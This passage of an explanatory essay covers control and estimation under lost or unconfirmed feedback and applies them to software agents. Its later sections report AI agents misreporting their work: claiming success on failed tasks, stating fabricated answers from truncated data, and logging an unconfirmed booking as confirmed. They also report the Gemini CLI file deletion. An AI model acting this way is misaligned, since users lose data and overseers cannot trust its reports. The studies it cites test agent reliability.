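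Suppose a program opens and closes valves in a chemical plant, and each command takes effect with probability 0.99. The program never checks the valves and records each one as being in the position it ordered. If failures are independent and no later command corrects an earlier failure, the probability that the whole record is correct after $n$ commands is $0.99^n$, which is 0.61 after 50 commands and 0.37 after 100.

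If the designers want the record to be right with probability at least 0.95, $n$ can be at most $\ln 0.95 / \ln 0.99 \approx 5.1$, so the program may issue five commands between checks. If commands failed a tenth as often, it could issue 51.

Now suppose the program inspects every valve after each tenth command and corrects its record. The probability that the record is right is 0.90 just before an inspection and averages about 0.95 over the cycle. These figures are the same after ten thousand commands as after ten. One command in a hundred still fails, but the program issues at most nine more before an inspection detects the failure. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether any of those nine could be dangerous with a valve in the wrong position.

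Failures often come together, because one broken cable can block every command. If a hundred commands fail together with probability 0.01 and otherwise all succeed, the expected number of failures is still one. The record is then right with probability 0.99, compared with 0.37 if the failures were independent, but when it is wrong, every entry made since the cable broke may be wrong.

### Errors that fade, accumulate or compound

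A controller's picture of a temperature or a distance is usually wrong by some amount. The standard model for such cases is

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + b\,u(k) + w(k).$$

Here $x(k)$ is the state at step $k$, such as a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane, and $u(k)$ is the command. $a$ measures how much of the current deviation carries over to the next step, and $b$ measures how strongly a command acts. The disturbance $w(k)$ is random, with average zero and variance $q$. The variance is the average squared disturbance, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the disturbance's typical size.

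Without measurements, the controller can only run the same equation on its own estimate $\hat{x}$, leaving out the disturbance it cannot predict:

$$\hat{x}(k+1) = a\,\hat{x}(k) + b\,u(k).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the error, $e(k+1) = a\,e(k) + w(k)$. The command has cancelled out, because for now the controller knows exactly what it ordered and what effect the order had. Squaring and averaging then gives the error variance $P$:

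$$P(k+1) = a^2 P(k) + q.$$

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, use the same rule, in a form that handles many variables at once, for each step on which a measurement fails to arrive. Starting from no error, the variance after $k$ steps is

$$P(k) = q\,\frac{a^{2k}-1}{a^2-1},$$

or simply $kq$ when $a = 1$. With $q = 1$, the standard deviation of the error grows as follows.

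| Steps without a measurement | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 58 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10 | about 125 million |

A heated room has $a$ below 1. If it is warmer than the thermostat's estimate, it loses heat faster than predicted, so part of the error disappears at each step. The error grows for a while and then levels off.

The stock in a warehouse has $a = 1$. If someone removes a box without recording it, the box stays missing from the shelf. Later unrecorded removals and returns accumulate, but some cancel each other, so the error grows only with the square root of time.

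A pole balanced on end has $a$ above 1, because the further it leans, the faster it falls. Engineers call such a process unstable. Each step enlarges all the earlier errors, and at $a = 1.2$ the error eventually doubles about every four steps. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2007) tests its methods on a model of an upright two-link robot arm with a motor at only one joint. The arm's fastest-growing error multiplies by 1.061 every 5 milliseconds, so it doubles in about 60 milliseconds.

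Unstable processes are qualitatively different because better equipment adds so little to the time a controller can wait for a measurement. Suppose the controller can tolerate a standard deviation of 10. With $a = 1$ it can wait 100 steps, and halving the size of the disturbances extends this to 400. With $a = 1.2$ it can wait 10 steps, and the same improvement extends this to only 14.

### Old measurements

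A measurement that arrives $d$ steps late describes the state as it was $d$ steps ago. The controller has to carry it forward through the model, and the error grows on the way just as it would with no measurements for $d$ steps. If the original reading had an error variance of $r$, the variance by the time the controller can use it is

$$a^{2d}\,r + q\,\frac{a^{2d}-1}{a^2-1}.$$

With $a = 1.2$ and a delay of ten steps, the error has a standard deviation of 9.2 even with a perfect sensor. Reading the sensor more often does not reduce this, since every reading is equally old when it arrives. A gap in the measurements raises the error only until the next one arrives, whereas a constant delay keeps it high permanently. Sinopoli and colleagues treat a significantly delayed measurement as lost, because it has to arrive in time for the controller to use it.

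The calculation also assumes that the controller accounts for the age of the reading. If it treats a ten-step-old reading as the present state, it leaves out the effect of its last ten commands and is likely to issue the same correction again.

### Commands that nobody confirms

So far, the controller has known that its commands took effect. Suppose instead that a command changes the state by 10 if it arrives and by nothing if it is lost, that it arrives with probability 0.9, and that no acknowledgement comes back. The best single estimate of its effect is the average, 9. This is wrong by 1 nine times in ten and by 9 one time in ten, so the command adds a variance of

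$$0.9 \times 1^2 + 0.1 \times 9^2 = 9.$$

If the disturbances have a variance of 1, this single command adds as much uncertainty as nine steps of disturbance. In general, for an arrival probability $p$,

$$P(k+1) = a^2P(k) + q + p(1-p)\,\big(b\,u(k)\big)^2.$$

The command no longer cancels out. Doubling its size quadruples the uncertainty it adds, while sending no command adds none.

Schenato and colleagues studied how to design a controller that receives measurements over one unreliable link and sends commands to the machinery over another. They compared two kinds of network, named after the internet's TCP and UDP protocols. On a TCP-like network, the controller learns within the same time step whether its command arrived, while on a UDP-like network it receives no acknowledgement. Unlike real TCP, the TCP-like network does not resend lost commands. *Optimal Control over Multiple Input Lossy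 Channels* (2019) explains that this is because an old command is no longer useful.

With acknowledgements, the separation principle, a classic result, still holds. An engineer can design the best estimator without knowing what the controller will do, and design the best controller as if the estimate were exact. Together, the two minimize the average squared deviation plus the squared command effort. Once the system has run for long enough, the best command is a fixed multiple of the estimate.

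Without acknowledgements, the estimator and the controller cannot be designed separately. Suppose the estimated state is 10 away from the target and a tenth of commands are lost. Ordering the full correction adds 9 to the variance of the estimation error. Ordering half of it adds only 2.25 but leaves the state about 5 off target even if the command arrives. The designer therefore has to weigh how far a command moves the state toward the target against how much uncertainty it adds at the next step.

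The best command also stops being a fixed multiple of the estimate. A sensor whose own error variance is $R$ reduces the controller's variance from $P$ to $PR/(P+R)$, which is less than $R$. A large command that makes $P$ much bigger may therefore do little harm if a measurement is likely to arrive, but it could do a lot of harm if several measurements are then lost. Schenato and colleagues showed the effect in a system with $a = b = 1$ and only two steps, and concluded that the best rule in general has no explicit formula. The rule becomes linear again if sensors measure the whole state without noise, since the controller can then deduce from the next measurement whether its command arrived. Even then, the size of the command affects the uncertainty, so separation fails.

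The missing acknowledgements also reduce how much loss the system can withstand. If a single-variable system has acknowledgements, the expected cost stays finite as long as measurements and commands each arrive with a probability above $1 - 1/a^2$, or 0.31 for $a = 1.2$. Without acknowledgements, and with noise-free measurement of the state, the arrival probabilities $\gamma$ for measurements and $\nu$ for commands must jointly satisfy

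$$a^2(\gamma + \nu - 2\gamma\nu) < \gamma + \nu - \gamma\nu.$$

If commands and measurements are equally likely to arrive, the probability for each must exceed 0.47. If every measurement arrives ($\gamma = 1$), the requirement for commands falls back to 0.31. For this limit, reliable feedback about the state can therefore make up for missing acknowledgements.

Going without acknowledgements may make little practical difference. *Optimal Control over Multiple Input Lossy Channels* proves that linear optimal control always performs worse without them, but Schenato and colleagues found networks with and without them comparable at moderate loss rates, and considered the simpler network, without acknowledgements, attractive. The case with acknowledgements is also idealised, since real acknowledgements take time and can be lost. *Optimal Sequence-Based LQG Control over TCP-like Networks Subject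 to Random Transmission Delays* (2012) therefore treats it as an upper bound on the performance of a real network.

Error also depends on how the machinery responds to a missing command. Schenato and colleagues simulated a system with $a = 1.2$ that lost half its commands. Over 10,000 runs, doing nothing when a command was lost gave better results than repeating the previous one, although they offered this only as an example. Another option is to send a sequence of future commands in each message, for the machinery to follow if the next messages fail. Schenato and colleagues also found in the arm model that moving the controller next to the motor improved control, even though the measurements then had to cross both unreliable links, because the controller could use estimates when a measurement was missing but could not make up for a missing command.

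### How often measurements must arrive

The threshold of $1 - 1/a^2$ comes from the earlier paper by Sinopoli and colleagues, which considers only the estimate. Each measurement arrives with probability $\lambda$, independently of the others. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) gives a simple derivation of the threshold.

The chance that exactly $j$ measurements in a row have gone missing is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^j$. After such a gap, the error variance is roughly proportional to $a^{2j}$. The average variance therefore behaves like the sum

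$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \big[a^2(1-\lambda)\big]^j .$$

Each additional missed measurement makes a gap rarer by a factor of $1-\lambda$ and its error variance larger by a factor of $a^2$. The sum is finite only if the first effect outweighs the second, so that $a^2(1-\lambda) < 1$, which means

$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

For $a = 1.2$, more than 31 per cent of measurements must arrive. A more precise sensor does not change this threshold, because precision affects only where the error starts.

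The result assumes a linear process with known $a$, $b$ and $q$, Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and measurements that are lost independently of one another. The controller must also know whether each measurement arrived. When several variables grow, applying the formula to the fastest-growing one gives only a lower bound on the threshold. For the two-link arm, the bounds from Schenato and colleagues put the threshold between 11 and 17 per cent, or at most 34 of the 200 measurements each second.

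Below the threshold, the average squared error grows without limit, but the estimate does not necessarily become useless. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009) showed that, under broad conditions, the error variance settles into a stable pattern of ups and downs if any fixed share of measurements arrives, however small. Below the threshold, the rare peaks are so high that the pattern has no finite average. Censi adds that the threshold depends on which measure of error is averaged. The average size of the error, without squaring, stays finite whenever $\lambda > 1 - 1/a$, which is only 0.17 for $a = 1.2$.

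A simulation that Sinopoli and colleagues present as evidence of a sharp transition supports this more cautious reading. For a system with a growth factor of 1.25 and a threshold of 0.36, they report that errors fell by about three orders of magnitude when the arrival rate rose from 0.3 to 0.4. But the plots are labeled 0.1 and 0.15, both below the threshold, and these labels are more plausible than the reported rates. The first plot's error of around 100,000 requires about 50 missed measurements in a row. The chance of missing any given 50 is about 1 in 200 at an arrival rate of 0.1, but about 1 in 55 million at 0.3. The simulation therefore shows that errors fall steeply as more measurements arrive, but not that they change abruptly at 0.36.

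For safety, the chance that the error exceeds a particular limit is more useful than either average. At $a = 1.2$ and an arrival rate of 0.2, the controller has gone at least 20 steps without a measurement about 1 per cent of the time, and the standard deviation of the error is then 58 or more. At an arrival rate of 0.4, this happens about 0.004 per cent of the time. An engineer can compare an error of this size with the width of the lane or the strength of the tank.

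### How much a measurement must convey

The arrival threshold applies when each measurement that arrives can be as detailed as the sensor allows. The data-rate theorem covers the opposite case, in which messages always arrive but can carry only a limited number of bits.

Suppose the controller knows that the state lies somewhere in an interval of width $W$. One step later, the interval has stretched to $aW$. A message of $R$ bits can pick out one of $2^R$ equal parts, which leaves a width of $aW/2^R$. To stop the interval from growing, the message must satisfy

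$$R \ge \log_2 a .$$

For $a = 1.2$ this is an average of 0.26 bits per step. The interval stretches by a factor of 1.73 in three steps, so one bit every three steps is enough to shrink it again. It stretches by a factor of 2.07 in four steps, so one bit every four steps is slightly too little. With several unstable variables, the required rates add up, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains in its survey of the theorem's many versions.

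If a message of fixed size is sent at every step, it must contain at least one whole bit for any $a$ from 1 up to 2. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that one bit is also sufficient. When no disturbance exceeds a known size $B$, the bit only has to indicate which side of the target the state is on. The controller then pushes the state the other way by an amount based on how far off it could be. For $a = 1.2$, this keeps the state within $2.5B$ of the target.

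If disturbances have no maximum size, one will eventually push the state outside the interval where the controller assumes it lies. From then on, the controller's corrections are far too small. In Kostina and colleagues' scheme, the sensor therefore occasionally uses a bit to report whether the state is still in that interval. If it is not, the controller stops issuing corrections and searches ever larger intervals until it finds the state. The bit resembles the "unknown" value in the door interlock, since the controller needs a way to register that its estimate of the state is no longer reliable.

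The theorem gives the minimum needed to keep deviations from growing without limit, and a safe system usually needs more. If noise can corrupt the bits themselves, the probability of very large deviations also becomes important. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that, over a broad class of noisy channels, this probability falls no faster than some power of the deviation's size, so very large deviations remain much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. In ordinary machinery, the number of bits is rarely the main obstacle. Kar and colleagues note that off-the-shelf converters easily supply enough precision, so lost and late measurements usually matter more.

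### What more frequent feedback cannot repair

Both limits assume that the state can eventually be determined from the sensor readings. Suppose a single gauge shows the combined contents of two tanks, and both tanks lose the same fraction of their contents at each step. A litre in the left tank then produces the same readings forever as a litre in the right tank, so reading the gauge more often does not show how the contents are divided.

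If the tanks lose different fractions, two successive readings are enough. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the fractions that remain after each step, and ignore noise and inflow. The readings are $y(0) = x_1 + x_2$ and $y(1) = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$, so the original contents of the first tank are

$$x_1 = \frac{y(1) - a_2\,y(0)}{a_1 - a_2}.$$

A system is observable if readings over time determine its state in this way. A system can be observable in theory but barely so in practice. For example, with $a_1 = 0.9$ and $a_2 = 0.8$, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of 1 litre in each reading typically becomes an error of about 13 litres in the estimate. More readings help to average out this noise, but if $a_1 = a_2$, the formula divides by zero and no number of readings can determine the state.

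Errors in an unobservable variable do limited harm if they fade by themselves, as they do in leaking tanks. If they grow, no rate of measurement keeps the estimate bounded. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013) therefore starts with systems that are observable when every measurement arrives, then determines what share of measurements can be lost before the estimation error becomes unbounded. Similarly, some landings at Warsaw produced the same weight and wheel-speed readings as flight, so reading those sensors more often would not have distinguished the two.

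A wrong value of $a$ or $b$ causes a different problem. Suppose the controller uses $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{b}$ in place of the true values. The error between measurements then follows

$$e(k+1) = a\,e(k) + (a-\hat{a})\,\hat{x}(k) + (b-\hat{b})\,u(k) + w(k).$$

Unlike random disturbances, the two new terms do not average out to zero. If the estimated state is 100 and $\hat{a}$ is too low by 0.1, the controller's prediction is too low by 10 at every step. Frequent measurements can correct each error soon after it appears, but the next step produces another.

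The controller also estimates its own accuracy wrongly, because it calculates $P$ from its model and not from its actual errors. If it uses $\hat{a} = 1.1$ when the true value is 1.2, it reports a standard deviation of 14.5 after 20 steps without a measurement, but the true figure is at least 58. It can detect this only by comparing its predictions with the measurements, as statistical tests for a changed process do.

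An error in $b$ can make feedback harmful. Suppose the controller measures the state perfectly at every step and orders exactly the correction that should bring it to zero, $u = -\hat{a}x/\hat{b}$. If $\hat{a}$ is correct, the next state is

$$x(k+1) = a\left(1 - \frac{b}{\hat{b}}\right)x(k) + w(k).$$

If the true $b$ is twice its assumed value, each correction overshoots, and with $a = 1.2$ the deviation changes sign and grows by 20 per cent at each step. If the true and assumed values have opposite signs, the deviation grows by a factor of 2.4 at each step, compared with 1.2 without control. This controller keeps the system stable only if the true $b$ is between about 17 and 183 per cent of its assumed value. A controller that made smaller corrections would keep the system stable at larger values of $b$, but a controller that assumes the wrong sign cannot succeed by acting more often.

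If $a$ and $b$ vary at random, any controller can cope with only so much variation over the long run. Sinopoli and colleagues call this the uncertainty threshold principle and regard their arrival threshold as another instance of it. If the parameters are uncertain but lie within known bounds, engineers can include those bounds in the design. Okano and Ishii (2012), in *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels*, derive conditions that combine the bounds with the data rate and the share of lost messages. A later paper, *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), studies the minimum data rate and, for systems with a single variable, the best way to divide up the readings. Neither result applies when the true parameters lie outside the bounds the designers chose.

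### Nonlinear systems, software agents and institutions

In a linear system, one value of $a$ applies everywhere, whereas in a nonlinear system the growth of an error depends on the state. A controller may therefore handle small deviations but lose control after a large one. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* points out that holding a nonlinear system near a point, keeping it within a region and recovering it from any state are fundamentally different problems. For linear systems, similar methods solve all three and lead to the same data-rate formula.

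A more general limit does exist. Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, consider a controller that must keep its average cost below a chosen level $D$ over $n$ steps. They calculate $F$, the smallest amount of new information about the state that the commands must reflect per step, and prove that the necessary data rate $R$ satisfies

$$F \le R \le F + \log_2(F + 3.4) + 2 + \frac{1}{n}.$$

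This result holds for both linear and nonlinear systems, but the gap between the bounds is wide when $F$ is small. If $F$ is 0.26 bits, the upper bound is about 4.1 bits. The proof shows that a suitable coding scheme exists, but not how to construct it. The result also assumes that the rules for how the system responds to commands are known, so it does not solve the problem of a wrong model.

For a software agent that edits files or runs other programs, the valve calculation applies most directly. The agent's operators can count how often commands fail and work out how long an unchecked sequence may be, provided they also examine whether failures cluster. The equation for $P$ is only an analogy, because nobody can give a single number for how far a folder of code is from its intended state. Errors also need not grow by a steady percentage. If an agent copies a set of files and then deletes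 the originals, a failed copy does no harm until the next command destroys the data.

The analogy is even looser for a company supervising a fleet or a regulator supervising a company. It is still useful to ask whether an uncorrected mistake would fade, accumulate or compound, and whether reports arrive faster than the situation changes. But a figure such as 31 per cent is meaningless for an inspection programme if nobody has defined or measured its $a$.

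Institutions also tend to violate the assumption that missing information is unrelated to the state. Sinopoli and colleagues mention a version of this in games where robots pursue one another across a field of sensors. A robot near the edge of the field is harder to see and is also in a different situation from one in the middle. Cruise's crash reports, which arrived on time but left out the dragging, are an institutional example. When bad news is more likely than good news to go missing, the number of reports that arrive is a poor measure of how accurate the regulator's picture is.

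## Checking that a command took effect

How much a controller can learn about its last command from an acknowledgement depends on the acknowledgement's source. The source may be the controller's own output, the machinery that received the command, or a measurement of the process that the command was supposed to change. An acknowledgement does not reveal faults that occur beyond its source in the chain from controller to process.

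### Grades of confirmation

Suppose a program orders a valve to open so that water will cool a vessel. It can obtain four grades of confirmation.

| Grade | Evidence | What it rules out | What can still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | The program's own log | The program never issued the command | Cut cable, stuck valve, blocked pipe | Almost none |
| Received | A reply from the valve's electronics | A broken link to the valve | Stuck valve, blocked pipe | A return link and a short wait |
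| Carried out | A switch that the valve moves as it opens | A valve that did not move | Blocked pipe, empty water tank | A sensor and the valve's travel time |
| Intended effect observed | A flow meter in the water pipe | Any fault that stops the water | A faulty meter, or water from another source | A sensor in the process and a wait for the process to respond |

The lower grades are still useful for diagnosis. If no water flows but a switch shows that the valve is open, the engineer can look for the fault in the pipe.

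Software often confirms only that it received a command, in a way that looks like confirmation that the command took effect. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four queries to a vendor's search service, and each returned the web's standard success code. A query for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, in the vendor's own format, returned 28,417 results. Writing the range as "51-200" instead of "51,200" returned 160,884, the same number as leaving out the company size. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned none. The success code confirmed that the server had received these last two queries, but the server had discarded or misunderstood part of each. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns information inadequate for the task, with no adequate disclosure of the problem.

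### A reactor that needs cooling water

Leveson cites an accident at a British batch chemical reactor in which no component failed. A simplified reactor of this type shows which grade of confirmation a safety constraint requires. A catalyst starts a reaction that gives off heat, and cooling water carries the heat away. The constraint is that no catalyst may enter the vessel unless water is flowing.

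The software sends a command to open the water valve, then one to open the catalyst valve. If it treats a sent command as a completed one, its process model shows water flowing as soon as it sends the first command. If the water valve sticks, the second command puts catalyst into an uncooled vessel.

A position switch on the water valve would detect that the valve had stuck, but not that a pipe was blocked or that a maintenance worker had left a hand valve closed upstream. A flow meter would detect all three faults, so the software should keep the catalyst valve shut until the meter shows at least the flow that the reaction needs. The meter should sit downstream of the part that does the cooling, so that it doesn't count water that leaks out before reaching that part.

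The vessel's temperature is closer to what the designers care about, but it is useless as a condition for adding the catalyst because the vessel is cool before the reaction starts, whether or not water is flowing. The software therefore needs the flow reading before it adds the catalyst and the temperature reading afterwards.

The controller must also keep reading the water flow meter while the reaction runs, because the water may stop later. If it does, closing the catalyst valve will not remove the catalyst already in the vessel, so the plant needs a second way to cool the vessel. Leveson recommends that a command that increases danger should require several inputs and be blocked by any failure, and that a command that reduces danger should have several ways to trigger it. Here, opening the catalyst valve could require both an open water valve and a measured water flow, while a loss of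 flow, a high temperature or an operator's button could each start the emergency cooling.

### The indicator light at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and coolant escaped. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve, on the same line.

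At Three Mile Island, an indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the relief valve. Knowing that a signal was sent is the lowest grade of confirmation. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the operators relied on the light, believed the valve had closed and did not heed other indications. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reports that the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity.

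The light was only one cause of the damage. Emergency pumps started automatically and injected water into the reactor. The operators had learned to watch the water level in the pressuriser, the tank below the relief valve, and they worried that the system was filling up, so they cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that without this cut the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve stuck open. The emergency procedure for a stuck valve also did not say that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

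The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The engineers therefore knew that operators needed feedback about this valve, but they connected the light to the command. The US Air Force explosion that Leveson describes involved the same wiring flaw, with the light marked "open" coming on when the operator pressed the button.

Fourteen seconds into the accident at Three Mile Island, an operator noted that the emergency feedwater pumps were running, but a closed valve on each of the two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. The operator had good evidence that the plant had carried out the command to start the pumps, but none that the command was having any effect. Two lights showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The operators opened the valves after eight minutes.

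### The file loss with Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, is a program in which a language model issues commands on a user's computer and reads the results. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the reported file loss to July 21, 2025, and attributes the account to the user, product manager Anuraag Gupta. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's analysis.

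Gupta had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent could not rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new one and moving the files there. The command to create the folder reportedly failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. If the destination does not exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead. With three files, A, B and C, and a new folder called "project", the sequence would have run as follows.

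| Command | State the agent assumed | State of the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Create "project" | An empty folder exists | No folder; A, B and C untouched |
| Move A to "project" | A is in the folder | A is now a file named "project" |
| Move B to "project" | A and B are in the folder | B is now the file named "project"; A is gone |
| Move C to "project" | All three are in the folder | C is now the file named "project"; A and B are gone |

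Listing the directory after the first command would have shown that the folder did not exist. No data was lost until the second move, because the first had only changed a file's name. A single read-only command at any point before the second move would have been enough to prevent the loss, provided the agent had acted on the result.

Gupta could not find the folder afterwards and asked the agent to undo its work. The agent tried to recover the files from the folder, which had never existed, so the same error in its process model also made the recovery fail.

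There is little evidence for the exact mechanism. Slashdot quotes the agent's explanation that the folder command "likely failed silently", but a model generated this text after the event. Whether a move overwrites an existing file without confirmation also depends on the command shell and its settings. The agent either ignored an error message from the folder command or received no feedback. A directory listing would have exposed the problem in both cases.

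### Experiments on agents and failed commands

To find out how often language-model agents miss such failures, researchers deliberately break the agents' tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks in simulated file systems, travel booking services and similar environments. Some trials had no fault, and the rest had one of four kinds. In three kinds, the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. In the fourth, it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60 per cent.

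The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials and a wrong value in 58.8 per cent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials without a fault. If they would have raised the same share of these reports anyway, the share of wrong values they actually detected is

$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44.$$

This correction is rough because the simulated environments sometimes produced real errors of their own. Asking the agent in the prompt to check each result did not improve detection.

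Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on real files and databases in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, comparing each final answer with the known truth. Many of the faults they introduced persisted when the agent tried again, so it had to find another route or admit it could not finish. Of the 2,100 runs, 45.6 per cent ended in a correct answer, 37.1 per cent in an honest failure and 17.3 per cent in a wrong answer stated as fact. The share of wrong answers ranged from 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 per cent for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B.

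Incomplete data caused the most trouble. When a tool returned a truncated but plausible result, 38.3 per cent of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3 per cent when the operating system refused access. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it added up only the half of the rows it received. In 91 per cent of runs with truncated or corrupted data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their figures support this only weakly, since the fault type explains about 6 per cent of the variance in wrong answers and the model about 4 per cent.

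The two studies differ on whether deliberation helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that wrong answers rose by 8.3 percentage points when they stopped the agents from reasoning in writing. In Kraishan's trials, models trained to reason at length detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts. The reasoning models changed their plans more often but recovered no better. Both findings may be right, because Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from one model and measured its final answers, while Kraishan compared two separately trained models and measured their immediate reactions.

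An agent can also confirm each action and still be wrong about the task. *RUIBench* (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, operate robots. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1 per cent of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9 per cent. The agents made most of these false claims without taking another look. They often already had the evidence they needed, since a separate judge that saw only the final images they had received recognised 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's. When told which actions had failed, the agent still claimed success in 81.2 per cent of failed episodes, compared with 87.5 per cent without that information. These figures come from one run of 30 tasks, so small differences among them mean little.

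Agents sometimes report success even after a tool has returned a failure, a partial result or an unknown outcome. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of risky agent behaviour, has a separate category for this. In one of its examples, only three of five files upload, but the agent reports that all five did.

A false belief can spread beyond the task where it arose. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a flight reservation page without having captured it. The agent then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed". Anyone who later checked the calendar would see what looked like independent evidence of the booking. *RITE* (2026) found that most of the errors planted in e-commerce tasks would change the final output, and that the damage varied greatly with the type of error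 and its place in the sequence.

These experiments provide little evidence about very long tasks. Kaynar and colleagues' tasks need a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task, and the reference solutions in Kraishan's study have a median of seven. An agent that works for hundreds of steps has many more chances to build on an unchecked result, but it may also come across evidence that lets it correct a mistake.

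### Designing the check

The sensor should be independent of the machinery it checks. Suppose a valve fails to open on one command in a hundred. A light connected to the command comes on every time, so when it is lit the chance that the valve has failed is still 1 in 100. Now suppose a separate sensor always confirms a valve that has opened, but also wrongly confirms 5 per cent of those that have not. After a confirmation, the chance of failure is

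$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.05} \approx 0.0005,$$

or about 1 in 2,000. If a fifth of valve failures also make the sensor report success, perhaps because the two share a power supply, the chance rises to about 1 in 400. Buying a better sensor would then help less than giving it its own supply.

For software, the equivalent is to read the state back with a separate command. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) pairs each action with a check that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The check can only read the state, so repeating it is harmless. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested such checks in 144 matched pairs of runs. They reduced incorrect claims about the final state by 0.28 on the paper's pooled score (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). They did not help a GPT model, because it already reported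 its results cautiously.

When no confirmation arrives in time, the controller should record the state as "unknown" rather than "failed", because the command may have worked and only the reply may have been lost. This applies to software too. Many databases take a moment to copy a change to all their servers, so a reading taken too soon shows the old state.

The deadline for confirmation has to satisfy

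$$t_{\text{response}} < T < t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{recovery}},$$

where $t_{\text{response}}$ is the slowest normal response, $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the command to harm if the command fails, and $t_{\text{recovery}}$ is the time that the fallback needs. Suppose the reactor software orders extra cooling during a reaction. If the water can take 6 seconds to reach the meter, the vessel becomes dangerous after 60 seconds and the emergency cooling needs 20, the deadline must lie between 6 and 40 seconds. If the emergency cooling needed 55 seconds, no deadline would work, and the designers would have to speed up the fallback or slow down the reaction.

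After an "unknown", the controller might send the command again. Repeating "open the valve fully" is safe, but repeating "open the valve another quarter turn" doubles the effect if the first command worked. Programmers call a command idempotent if repeating it leaves the same state as giving it once. Payment commands are hard to write this way, so a payment system can give each order a unique number and ignore duplicates.

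Commands also need an expiry time. Leveson describes a test on a B-1A bomber in which an engineer in the cockpit ordered the weapons bay door to close while a mechanical lock was holding it open for maintenance. The command stayed active. Several hours later, a mechanic removed the lock, and the door closed and killed a worker.

If confirmation never comes, the controller needs a safe state. Before the reaction starts, the reactor is safe with the catalyst valve shut. A file agent can stop before the next command that it cannot undo. An agent that answers questions needs permission to give no answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents received plausible but wrong numbers along with a warning based on evidence, and still gave wrong answers 70.1 per cent of the time. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined"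 cut this to 18.2 per cent, although the rate ranged from 0 to 59 per cent among models. Without evidence that a result was suspect, the same prompt had no effect. Arithmetic can provide such evidence, because the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not must equal the total.

People usually check the commands they give each other with a spoken read-back. For example, a pilot repeats an air traffic controller's instruction, and the controller corrects any mistake. This catches mishearing, but it confirms only that the pilot received the instruction. Someone still has to report that the action is complete, preferably after looking to see that it is.

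The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 without a report that its bow doors were closed. The crew member responsible for closing them was asleep. The first officer would normally have stayed to make sure they were closed, but he had returned to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. Leveson recounts that the captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light for them, so he could only assume they were closed. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized, killing 193 people. If the rule had been to stay in port until someone reported the doors closed, the captain would not have left on that assumption.

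### The costs of confirmation

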